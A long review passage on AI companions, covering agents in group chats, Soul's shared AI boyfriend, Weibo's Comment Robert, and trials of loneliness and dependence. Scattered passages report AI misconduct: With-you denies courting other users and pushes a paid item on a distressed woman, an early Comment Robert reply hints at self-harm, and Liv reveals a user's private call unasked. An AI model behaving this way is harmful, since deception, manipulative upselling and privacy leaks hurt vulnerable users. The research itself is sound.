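The friends also distinguished between agents. When somebody summoned Meta AI, the assistant that Meta builds into WhatsApp, a member told it, "you're excused, please leave", while Liv stayed. Borges and Gill suggest that people rank AI systems and defend those with a fuller identity, though they note that this rests on one incident. The member may have preferred a friend's creation to a company's. Balthazar later joined a group with Liv, and the two agents exchanged jokes about a robot uprising. Borges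 and Gill ask what will happen when three people in a group of five each bring an agent, but their evidence doesn't cover that case.

An agent's memory also creates privacy problems in a group chat. When a friend proposed lunch one Friday, Liv answered that Borges was free apart from a family call at 11pm, though he had not asked it to mention the call. Liv could also store whatever the friends wrote or posted, including the baby's photo, on a server that Borges controlled. The mother had agreed to have Liv in the chat, but nobody had told her what it might keep. Borges and Gill therefore separate consent to an agent's presence from consent to its processing of what people say.

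OpenAI took a more cautious approach when it brought ChatGPT into group chats. According to Borges and Gill, ChatGPT doesn't use personal memories there or create new ones. This protects the other members. It probably also makes attachment less likely, because an agent with no memories of its users is easy to replace, but nobody has tested this.

Members also couldn't tell whether Borges had asked Liv for a particular message, had set up a standing instruction weeks before, or had no part in it. This makes it unclear who is responsible for a restaurant booking, and it affects how much a birthday greeting means to a friend, because Borges may have meant it as a kindness or may not have thought of the friend at all.

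### One boyfriend for everybody

Soul is a Chinese app on which mostly young people meet strangers and look for dates. In September 2024 it added AI companions, including a boyfriend called "With-you". Every user gets the same boyfriend and chats with him in private, but he also has a public profile and a feed like anyone else on Soul. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 15 women and one gay man who had used With-you for at least three weeks. They also analysed 56 of the character's public posts, and Lai kept a diary of about 30 entries while talking to him every day.

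Some of the women interviewed clearly used the AI boyfriend as a safe haven. One valued getting an instant reply at two in the morning, and another, whose mother had died by suicide, took her grief to him. Soul users can also easily compare him with people. A man Lai met through the app's random voice chat asked whether she was a pig for sleeping so long. Lai wrote afterwards that the AI boyfriend wasn't particularly clever but was at least respectful.

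Many participants nevertheless thought he moved too fast. He called one woman "baby" from the start, and when another asked him to slow down, he replied that he was her husband and saw no reason not to express intimacy. Lai and Cheon call this "fast-food intimacy" and contrast it with *hanxu*, a Chinese ideal of reserve in which people earn closeness gradually. He also had a poor memory, and one participant was shocked when he called her by a stranger's name. Such a mistake would be unsettling in a private companion app, and here it was also an awkward reminder that he was courting many other people.

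Lai wrote in a diary about finding women in Soul's public area who called themselves With-you's wife and posted their conversations with him. Lai felt angry and betrayed, and confronted him. He denied it and asked whether Lai was jealous. A few days later, after Lai had seen more such posts, he insisted that he had only one wife. Lai concluded that "he was everyone's soulmate, and no one's at the same time."

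Lai and Cheon report that participants also noticed him saying similar things to many users and came to see him as a "player". However, the participant they quote complains that he flirted without wanting to be her boyfriend, and doesn't mention rivals. The evidence of jealousy therefore comes mostly from one researcher, who had started a relationship with him to study him. It is still informative, because someone who talked to him only out of habit would have little reason to be jealous of his other users.

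Seeing the other women also weakened the bond. Lai stopped believing the promises, and participants responded to such doubts by treating him as entertainment or holding back emotionally. Among Borges's friends, other people's affection for Liv seems to have strengthened the bond. The most likely reason is that people expect to share a friend but not a husband. Researchers could test this by presenting one agent to some users as a friend and to others as a partner, then showing everyone the messages it had sent to other people. If the explanation is right, the messages should put off the partner group more.

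The app also reminded users that With-you was a product. A bar on the screen measured a user's intimacy with him, and users could pay to fill it faster. When one woman confided in him at a low moment, he suggested that she buy a virtual teddy bear ice cream. Another woman asked why he needed her money when he presented himself as a wealthy chief executive.

Because Soul is a dating app, its AI boyfriend, With-you, also competes with its human users. One participant said she was practising with him to feel more confident about dating. Another had come to think that she might prefer not to date at all if she couldn't find a man like him. Sixteen interviews can't show which outcome is more common, or whether the second woman would have found a man she liked if she had never met With-you.

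### Agents that approach the user

With-you can call people "baby" only after they open a chat with him. Microsoft's XiaoIce, Snapchat's My AI and Meta's AI characters have also let people talk to an agent in apps where they already talk to friends. On the Chinese network Weibo, an agent called Comment Robert replies to people's posts without an invitation. It is openly identified as a machine on its account, which had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025.

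*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 3,946 exchanges that users submitted during 2024 to the "Robert Victims Alliance", a community of more than 390,000 people who share what Robert has said to them. Some users thanked Robert or called it "little radish head", while others were angry at replies they found sarcastic or insincere. Most of the exchanges concerned relationships, daily life, study or work. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that users often approached Robert as an emotionally responsive agent. But Robert initiated the exchanges, so their subjects partly reflect which posts the program selected.

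They also used software to rate the emotion in each original post, in Robert's reply and in the user's reaction. Unhappy posts often led to happier reactions, and some cheerful posts led to anger. Robert may well have comforted people, but someone who writes at a low point will often feel better later anyway. People also submit a reply to the Alliance because it was funny, touching or outrageous, so the thousands of comments that made no impression on anyone are missing.

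Robert's worst replies show that an agent can do harm without offensive words. An automated test for abusive language gave its comments low scores on average, but when the researchers read a sample, they found that an early version had answered a user's complaint about confiscated razor blades with a joke suggesting another way to self-harm. A private companion could produce the same reply, but on Weibo other people could at least see it and object. However, a community devoted to Robert's funniest failures may also encourage people to laugh at a reply that should worry them.

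Affectionate nicknames are evidence of fondness, but nothing in the study shows that users sought Robert out in distress or missed it when it was silent. Users could not rely on it to answer, so it could hardly serve as a safe haven. Over the year, submissions about personal feelings declined, while those from fans of celebrities, games and comics held steady or grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that users may have adjusted their expectations. This would fit Heyselaar's view that people respond socially to a technology mainly while it is new.

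Robert did create a large community of people who talked to one another about it. Borges reports that his group chats became busier after Liv joined because it gave his friends something to test and joke about, though he admits that the novelty may wear off. An agent in a group could become a shared subject of conversation, as a television series does, rather than replace time with people, which is the usual worry. A study that measured only how much people talked to the agent would miss this.

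### Virtual influencers

A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character with a social media following. Lil Miquela, one of the best known, had 3 million Instagram followers in August 2022. In *The effect of different types of virtual influencers on consumers’ emotional attachment*, Yan, Xia and colleagues (2024) compared characters that pass for human with cartoon humans and with non-human figures such as animals or objects. They argue that followers form weaker attachments to the lifelike characters because these give them less of a sense of being with someone, and they report that their experiments support this.

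They offer two explanations for this weaker presence. A figure that is almost but not quite human can seem eerie, an effect known as the uncanny valley, and people have to work harder to make sense of it. A cartoon rabbit doesn't cause this difficulty because nobody wonders whether it is real. This may help explain why a cartoon like Ani can work as a companion.

Outside the laboratory, the types of character also differ in what they post. Among leading virtual influencers, Yan and colleagues place 13 of the 20 lifelike ones in beauty, fashion and lifestyle, whereas most of the cartoon humans provide entertainment such as music or games. A follower may feel closer to a cartoon because its posts are funny and don't advertise products. "Attachment" here means closeness and affection, a weaker sense than in Bowlby's theory, so a follower can score highly without ever turning to the character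 for comfort.

These results may not apply to agents that reply. *Digital Human Obsession in Immersive Environment*, Dang's review of 35 publications, distinguishes digital human "puppets" from digital human "agents". If a marketing team writes a character's posts, the character is closer to a puppet, and a follower's bond with it is parasocial in Horton and Wohl's original sense. Once a language model answers each follower, the character gains the responsiveness that De Freitas considers central to attachment, and its appearance might then matter less than what it says.

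### Partners and onlookers

An agent can also affect people who never speak to it. *Detecting “Ripples” of AI-Human Interaction* calls such effects "social ripples" and looks for them in 899 comments collected in China up to September 2025. The comments respond to three items, each further removed from the commenters' own lives: a post about how AI can magnify a person's view of themselves, a man's account of losing his girlfriend to an AI, and an interview programme about women with AI partners.

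A man wrote on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that after losing her job, his girlfriend stayed at home, talked to an AI for more than ten hours a day and slept at odd hours. She eventually left him, announced her new relationship online, and posted a cartoon of herself with her AI boyfriend. Some people who replied felt sorry for him, while others mocked him or took her side. The study presents the case as evidence that AI can break up couples by competing for affection. AI may have done so here, but only the man's version is available, and unemployment or an unhappy relationship could have led her both to turn to the AI and to leave him.

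The study also finds that discussion becomes more abstract with distance. People swapped experiences and warnings under the first item, argued about the couple under the second, and debated love, consciousness and human nature under the third. But the third item was an interview programme presented by a professor of the philosophy of technology, which would attract philosophical comments regardless of distance. A fairer test would show different people the same story and vary only whether it was about a friend or a stranger.

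Some of the word counts are even weaker evidence. In the comments on the first item, "victim" and "persecution" occurred together five times, and *Detecting “Ripples” of AI-Human Interaction* treats this as key evidence that users recast their conversations with AI as stories of victimhood. But the post described a woman who had come to see herself as a victim of manipulation after confiding in ChatGPT, so the commenters may simply have been discussing her.

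Commenters on that first post tried to correct the bond, warning that AI flatters its users and is no substitute for a psychologist. Companion forums can instead reinforce such bonds. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) describes communities such as r/Replika as places where users share their conversations, look for validation and come to see bonds with AI companions as normal. A user ridiculed on Zhihu can look for approval in such a forum. Researchers who find strong attachment there therefore have to ask whether the forum strengthened it or attracted people who were already attached.

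## Randomised experiments on companionship, loneliness and dependence

People in companion forums chose to be there, so their attachment shows little about how a companion would affect someone who had not sought one. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who talks to the AI. Since 2024, researchers have run trials lasting from a single conversation to four weeks. People often feel less lonely straight after talking to a companion, but the longer trials give little evidence that weeks of these conversations make them less lonely overall.

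### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report the most encouraging results. They took up the question after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that lonely people used the app and that it made them feel better. In their first experiment, they assigned people to chat with an AI companion, talk to a person, watch YouTube videos or do nothing for one session. Participants rated their loneliness before and after. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. It also helped more than people had predicted, so some lonely people may never try a companion because they underestimate how much it would help.

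One weakness of before-and-after ratings is that participants who see the same loneliness question again after a friendly chat can guess which answer the researchers hope for. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness only afterwards, and the companion still helped, though participants could still guess what the study was about.

Another of their experiments tested why companions help. The team compared a companion it had designed with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could perform only basic tasks. How competently the chatbot kept up the conversation helped to explain the fall in loneliness, but whether people felt heard mattered more. Feeling heard meant feeling that the chatbot had received their words with attention, empathy and respect. This fits De Freitas's later claim that perceived empathy and validation make companions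 strong attachment objects, although feeling heard for one session is much less than attachment.

The longest experiment in the series ran for seven days, and the companion kept reducing loneliness throughout the week. This does not show that people became less lonely in general, because a companion could relieve loneliness every evening while the person's life stayed just as lonely. To find out, researchers have to ask people after several weeks how lonely their lives are in general.

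### Replika against word games, and a chatbot against a fellow student

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 participants either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. According to De Freitas's summary of the results, Replika had no overall effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

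A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison will usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average) but will often miss a difference of 0.2. Guingrich and Graziano's result is therefore evidence against a large benefit or a large harm, but a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

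Participants who wanted more social contact tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger influence on how they dealt with other people. The word-game group showed no such pattern. The experiment randomised who used Replika, but not how human they thought it was, so the link between seeing it as human and reporting more influence is a correlation. People who readily see a mind in a chatbot may also be more likely to say that it changed them.

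Four weeks after the trial, the researchers found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may be the most likely to form a habit.

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, compared a chatbot with a human texting partner, a harder test than a comparison with word games, which offer no company. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes her thesis trial of 296 students in their first semester, when many had yet to make friends. For two weeks, some texted another, randomly chosen first-year student. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to give consistent support based on research on relationships. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

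UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot, Sam, did no better than the journal, even though a conversation offers much more to respond to than a single written sentence. Here too, with roughly 100 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a small advantage for Sam.

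De Freitas and colleagues had found an AI companion about as good as a person, but Sam did worse than a fellow student. The simplest explanation is that students can become friends with each other but not with a chatbot in a trial. Two first-year students share a campus, sit the same exams and may meet for lunch, so each exchange can build on the last. That difference hardly has time to matter in a single session. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, showing that loneliness falls most after good one-to-one contact with another person.

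In Li's experiment, the researchers supplied the human partner, a student who had agreed to text every day. Most lonely people can't arrange that, so the result doesn't mean they should always choose a human. But a university can pair new students at little cost, and on this evidence that would help them more than giving each one a chatbot.

### Text, voice and the number of minutes

The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is larger and more complicated. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on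 any topic).

The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire, at the start and again at the end:

- loneliness, averaged on a scale from 1 to 4
- how much people socialised with family and friends
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use, such as use that a person cannot control

The average participant scored 2.22 for loneliness at the start, a little below the middle of the scale.

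In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used voice appeared less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among those who used the chatbot most, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations seemed to leave people slightly lonelier and somewhat less dependent than open ones. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues report that neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Anyone who cites this trial as proof that voice companions are safer or more dangerous than text is relying on results from the first version.

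One problem with the earlier finding is that it depended on how long people talked, and random assignment doesn't keep groups alike once researchers sort people by something they did after being assigned. Suppose an engaging voice keeps mildly curious people talking for twenty minutes, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing twenty-minute voice users with twenty-minute typists would then mean comparing curious people with lonely ones, and the voice would look good for a reason unrelated to its effects.

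The revised result does not rule out a small effect. Each of the three modes had about 330 users, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of around 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.15 points on the loneliness scale. The trial is also weak evidence about elaborate voice companions whose personas users have cultivated for months, because its participants talked to ChatGPT.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. This finding is observational, even though the trial was randomised, because participants chose how long to talk. Journalists and campaigners could easily mistake it for experimental evidence that heavy use does harm.

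Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this solves only part of the problem. If a participant's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he may talk to ChatGPT every night and finish the month lonelier than he began it. His starting score was ordinary, so adjusting for it would not account for the breakup. Heavy use could still have made some people lonelier. Researchers could test this by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants to talk for half an hour a day and the rest for five minutes.

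The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. If everyone's loneliness had fallen over the month, the chatbot might have been the cause, but so might something else, such as better weather. Researchers can use the trial to compare versions of a chatbot, but not to determine whether using one is better than not using one.

### Varying how far a model seeks a relationship

Hannah Rose Kirk, who proposed socioaffective alignment, led a British trial that tested some of the ideas behind it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, talked about feelings and experiences they claimed to have had, and expressed a personal interest in the user, while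 the colder ones were formal and distant.

The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector rather than with written instructions, which users can often get a model to ignore. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and the researchers trained another list that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to those numbers. They multiplied this list by a chosen amount before adding it. A multiplier of 0 left the model unchanged, +1 made it as warm as the experiment allowed, and −1 made it as cold. In a separate test with 297 people, warmth rose steadily with the multiplier and the model's replies stayed coherent.

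In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to reflect the British population, talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. About 89% completed the trial.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. The declining appeal of the warm versions agrees with the study Heyselaar cites, whose participants liked a chatbot less with each conversation.

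Measures of attachment moved differently:

| Warm versions compared with cold ones | Difference, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

The sadness increased over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". The distinction comes from research on addiction, where a person may keep craving something that gives less and less pleasure. Couples also lose their early excitement as their bond deepens, which is not generally considered addiction, but they usually come to understand each other better. In this trial, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week,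 and by more with the warm versions.

The increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attachment theory would predict this, since separation distress appears when a separation is near. But one questionnaire answer about sadness is modest evidence of a bond, so the team also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who did had reported much more sadness than those who did not. But the warm versions together drew goodbyes at about the same rate as the cold versions together, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The goodbyes are therefore less clear evidence than the questionnaires that warmth creates attachment.

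Attachment was strongest at a multiplier of +0.5 and weaker at +1. Participants seem to have found extreme warmth off-putting, much as some women on Soul recoiled when With-you called them "baby" from the start. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 language models and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about +0.3, which is closer to the level that produced the most attachment than to neutral. To reduce attachment, a developer would have to make a model less warm, or so warm that people disliked it.

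Participants could tell when the model remembered them, but memory did not make it more engaging, and most of its other effects were small or absent. This was surprising because Kirk's earlier work had treated memory and personalisation as important reasons why people come to see an exchange as a relationship. Twenty short conversations may not have given the model much worth remembering. Warmth also created an illusion of memory: people felt that a warm version without memory had adapted to them more than a cold version did.

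### Mood, health and dependence in the British trial

People felt somewhat better immediately after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded with repetition. Warmth made no detectable difference to the measures of health taken before and after the month. For emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, the estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This interval is narrow enough to make even a modest average effect of warmth over four weeks unlikely. For social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, the estimate was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

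People who discussed emotional and personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Because topics were assigned at random, the conversations probably caused this tiny difference. It doesn't show that talking about feelings harmed anyone's emotional health, since discussing politics might have improved it.

Kirk and colleagues tested those explanations using a second trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once and answered the same questions a month later. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than this group, and those who had discussed their feelings had about the same. This suggests that emotional conversations did no direct harm, but that people who had them missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations. This evidence is weaker because people were not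 randomly assigned between the two trials. The printed figures also contain an error. The paper gives the gain from political conversations as 0.09 standard deviations with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, but the estimate should be at the centre of an interval of this kind.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings changed, because averages can hide a minority who fare badly. About 23% came to like the AI less while becoming sadder at parting from it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. With a warm AI and emotional subjects, the combination closest to real companionship, it was one more for every 11.

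The outcome behind those numbers is much milder than the word "dependence" suggests. Someone who grew a little bored and was a little sad that the study was ending could fit the pattern while sleeping well and seeing friends. The trial does show that a design choice can strengthen people's attachment without improving their health. This is close to the social reward hacking that Kirk had warned of, because a company that trained its model on users' first impressions would choose the warm versions, even though their appeal fades.

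### Taking AI away

Most trials give people a chatbot, but in the summer of 2026 a team led from Stanford University tested the effect of giving up AI assistants. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid about half of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

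Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group. People also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Their working hours did not measurably change, and their general well-being and emotional state did not measurably improve. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

To see how large this is, it helps to turn it into points. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, one standard deviation of loneliness was 0.77 points on the scale from 1 to 4. If Zhao's participants varied about as much, then

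0.10 × 0.77 ≈ 0.08 points.

On a questionnaire with eight questions, each answered from 1 to 4, a fall of 0.08 in the average answer lowers the total score by about 0.6, on a scale from 8 to 32. In a group of ten people, this could mean that six lower one answer by one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely", and the other four answer as before. People would not notice such a small change in themselves. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who gave up AI would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving up AI had no effect. The later effect of 0.16 is equivalent to everyone changing one answer by about one step.

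The same average could also arise if one person in ten dropped six points, which that person would certainly notice, and the rest did not change. In written answers, about 42% of those who gave up AI described better social lives and about 42% described little or no change, so experiences did differ. A small average effect can also matter when a billion people use a product. But a small effect is easier to produce by accident, and this trial has several weak points.

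Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for a fortnight may have felt they ought to report some benefit. They could earn an $80 bonus for giving it up, compared with $5.71 for the control group. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for the dropouts, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

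If the effect is real, it probably has little to do with attachment. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot that helps with such things removes a reason to talk to someone. De Freitas suspects that users give AI companions the care their friends would have received, but Zhao and colleagues' explanation would apply even to people who feel nothing for ChatGPT.

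*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found the effect named in its title. If a flattering chatbot makes friends seem like hard work, someone may also see them less, even if they grow no fonder of the chatbot.

The trial is also relevant to the link between heavy use and loneliness in the study by Fang and colleagues. The benefit of stopping was practically the same however long people said they had used AI each day, whereas the heaviest daily users should have gained most if long daily sessions make people lonely. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The similar benefit across levels of daily use makes it more likely that much of the link between minutes and loneliness comes from the kind of person who talks for longer. The evidence is inconclusive, since people estimate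 their own minutes badly and Zhao's participants were mostly not using AI for company.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the comparison groups stand side by side.

| Trial | Length | Compared | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session | A companion with a person, videos or nothing | The companion helped about as much as a person |
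| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Replika with word games | No overall difference |
| Li | Two weeks | A chatbot with a fellow student or a journal | Only the fellow student helped |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Text with two voices, and three kinds of topic | No significant difference in the revised analysis |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warm versions of a model with cold ones | No detectable difference in social health |
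| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | Two weeks without AI with one day without it | Slightly lower without AI |

An AI companion can reduce loneliness more than spending fifteen minutes doing nothing, but less than talking to a classmate. It can also reduce loneliness for an evening without changing a person's loneliness score a month later. The questions used to measure loneliness also differ. Someone who has just enjoyed a conversation can truthfully report feeling less lonely at that moment, and still truthfully answer on a longer questionnaire that they often lack company.

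For someone with nobody to call at three in the morning, the right comparison is with having nothing, and there the companion does well. Relief can be worth having even if it is temporary, as with a painkiller. It is also reassuring that participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial and in Kirk's talked to an AI for weeks without becoming measurably lonelier on average. If companions quickly isolated most of the people who tried them, trials of this length should have found some sign of it.

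On harm, Kirk's trial shows that warmth can make people want more of an AI without making them healthier, and Zhao's suggests that even ordinary use slightly reduces human contact. Neither effect is dramatic over a few weeks. Both could grow over years, because a person who stops asking friends for help may have fewer friends to ask later, or they could fade, as the appeal of the warm versions did. A four-week trial is too short to establish which will happen. An average over several hundred mostly healthy volunteers also cannot rule out serious harm to one person in a thousand.

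Most participants in these trials also had not chosen a companion. Researchers assigned them one, or ChatGPT, and they talked to it because they had agreed to. Only 5% of Kirk's sample had used an AI designed for companionship in the past year. Someone who has spent two years building a partner on Replika might gain more than these volunteers did, because they have found something that suits them, or might have more to lose. Zhao's method could in principle include such people, but she accepted only participants who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most attached users would be the least likely to agree.

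A trial with a waiting list would better test the people companion apps are sold to. Researchers could recruit people who have just decided to download a companion app, give half of them access at once and ask the others to wait three months. Everyone in the trial would have chosen a companion, nobody would have to give one up, and the comparison would be with whatever lonely people do without one. The trial would need to measure loneliness both in the moment and over the month, as well as something that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as how often they saw friends. It would still not show what happens in the second year.

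## Studies of robots and animated avatars

In nearly all of those trials, people interacted with the AI through text or voice. A face or body might strengthen attachment by adding social presence, which *How to express social presence* describes as the feeling of being with a real person. A robot can seem attentive by turning its head towards a speaker, which text cannot do. But greater presence does not necessarily increase attachment. Fang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a more expressive voice and found no significant effect on loneliness or dependence.

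### The same agent with and without a body

To isolate the effect of a body, researchers have to compare agents that say the same things with and without one. *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. For 15 days, 38 university students did exercises that teach people to question distressing thoughts. Some used a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Others used the same model through Blossom, a small robot with a grey crocheted cover. Blossom read the replies aloud and moved its head as if breathing. The rest filled in ordinary worksheets.

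Distress fell significantly among students who used the robot or the worksheets, but not among those who used the chatbot. The robot also reduced anxiety within a session on more days than the other two methods combined. These results favour the robot over the chatbot, but worksheets have no social presence, so presence can't fully explain them. With only about a dozen students per group, a similar fall in distress could be statistically significant in one group but not another. The robot also added a voice, so the trial can't separate the effect of a body from that of speech.

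*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) examines transcripts from 26 students who did similar exercises at home for two weeks. Their engagement and a measure of intimacy rose over time with a robot and fell with a chatbot. The rise with the robot looks more like a growing bond than any other result in these comparisons, and it contrasts with Kirk's trial, where the appeal of the warm chatbots faded. However, the set-up is so similar to Kian and colleagues' that the students are probably the same people, in which case the two papers are one piece of evidence.

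Konijn, Peeper and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, compared three versions of a short course for students who felt lonely during the pandemic: a text website, the same website with an avatar, and NAO, a small humanoid robot. They kept NAO still because the avatar couldn't move. Four people dropped out, all from the text group, which left 39. If people were equally likely to leave each group, all four would come from the same group about one time in 27. This hints that a figure of some kind keeps people coming back, but the robot was no better at this than the avatar. Finishing three sessions in a week also doesn't show that someone has become attached to the figure.

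An animated body can even do slightly worse than a voice alone. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated support agents with and without a virtual human body:

| Average rating | Voice only | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.5 | 7.05 |
| Quality | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Effectiveness | 8.15 | 7.2 |

Only the gap in effectiveness is large compared with how much individual ratings varied, and these are raw averages, so the pattern may not recur.

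Physical robots do better when compared with avatars. *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024) cites an experiment by Rahman in which people working on a task generally trusted a humanoid robot more than a virtual human. Konijn and colleagues cite a review of 38 studies that also found an advantage for physical bodies over virtual ones. Being in the same room may therefore matter more than having a face. But people who trust a robot to help with a task won't necessarily turn to it when they are distressed.

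*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds an animated figure to a commercial voice AI without changing its voice or replies, so researchers can now randomise the figure alone and better isolate its effect.

### Companion robots and older people

Most trials of companion robots involve older people, many of them in care homes. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, pooled 19 studies with 1,083 participants and found that robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations. That is far more than any lasting effect in the chatbot trials, but there are good reasons to think the estimate is too high.

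The studies showed signs of publication bias, which arises when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash argue that bad results should be rare because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier, but the missing studies could be ones in which the robot had no effect. Eleven of the 19 studies had no control group. The other eight showed a larger average effect, 0.88, which Mehrabi and Ghezelbash see as a sign that rigorous tests measure the benefit better. A more likely reason is that one of the eight, a Turkish hospital study of a robotic cat with 18 patients in each group, reported a very large improvement.

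Robot pets, humanoids and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa did about equally well. However, the analysis is too imprecise to rule out a large effect of having a body, because the confidence interval for the difference between voice assistants and robot pets extends a full standard deviation in each direction.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared robots with other agents more directly, among older people without cognitive impairment. Loneliness fell by 0.48 standard deviations in four robot studies and by 0.27 in six studies of chatbots, voice assistants and screen characters. The interval for the robots runs from 0.02 to 0.94, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Both figures compare loneliness before and after use, so some of the fall might have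 happened anyway. Only one of the 17 studies in the review used a large language model, so most of this evidence concerns machines much less fluent than those now on sale.

A Japanese randomised trial shows how hard it can be to tell what the robot contributes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports on 73 lonely people who lived alone in or near Tokyo. Their average age was 82, and almost all were women. About half received BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, and the others received nothing. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). That is about 0.3 standard deviations, and less than half the 7-point difference the trial was designed to detect.

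Trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, received each participant's voice messages and wrote sympathetic replies for BOCCO emo to speak. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. One 90-year-old woman said that talking to BOCCO was like talking to a person. Murayama and Takase expect the result to hold for automated robots, because people who use those describe similar experiences. But the trial mainly shows that lonely people benefit from regular messages written by other people, and it can't show whether the messages were more comforting from a robot than they would have been by telephone.

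The control group later received the robot as well, and Murayama and Takase's *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (2026) examined who had improved most. People with the least social contact beforehand improved most, which makes sense if they had the greatest unmet need for conversation. The analysis is exploratory, and one result is puzzling. The paper reports that the group given the robot first improved less than the group that waited. But the first group's loneliness fell by 3.7 points and the average fall for everyone was 2.6, so the second group's must have fallen by only about 1.5. The researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but that seems unlikely to have reversed the order so strongly.

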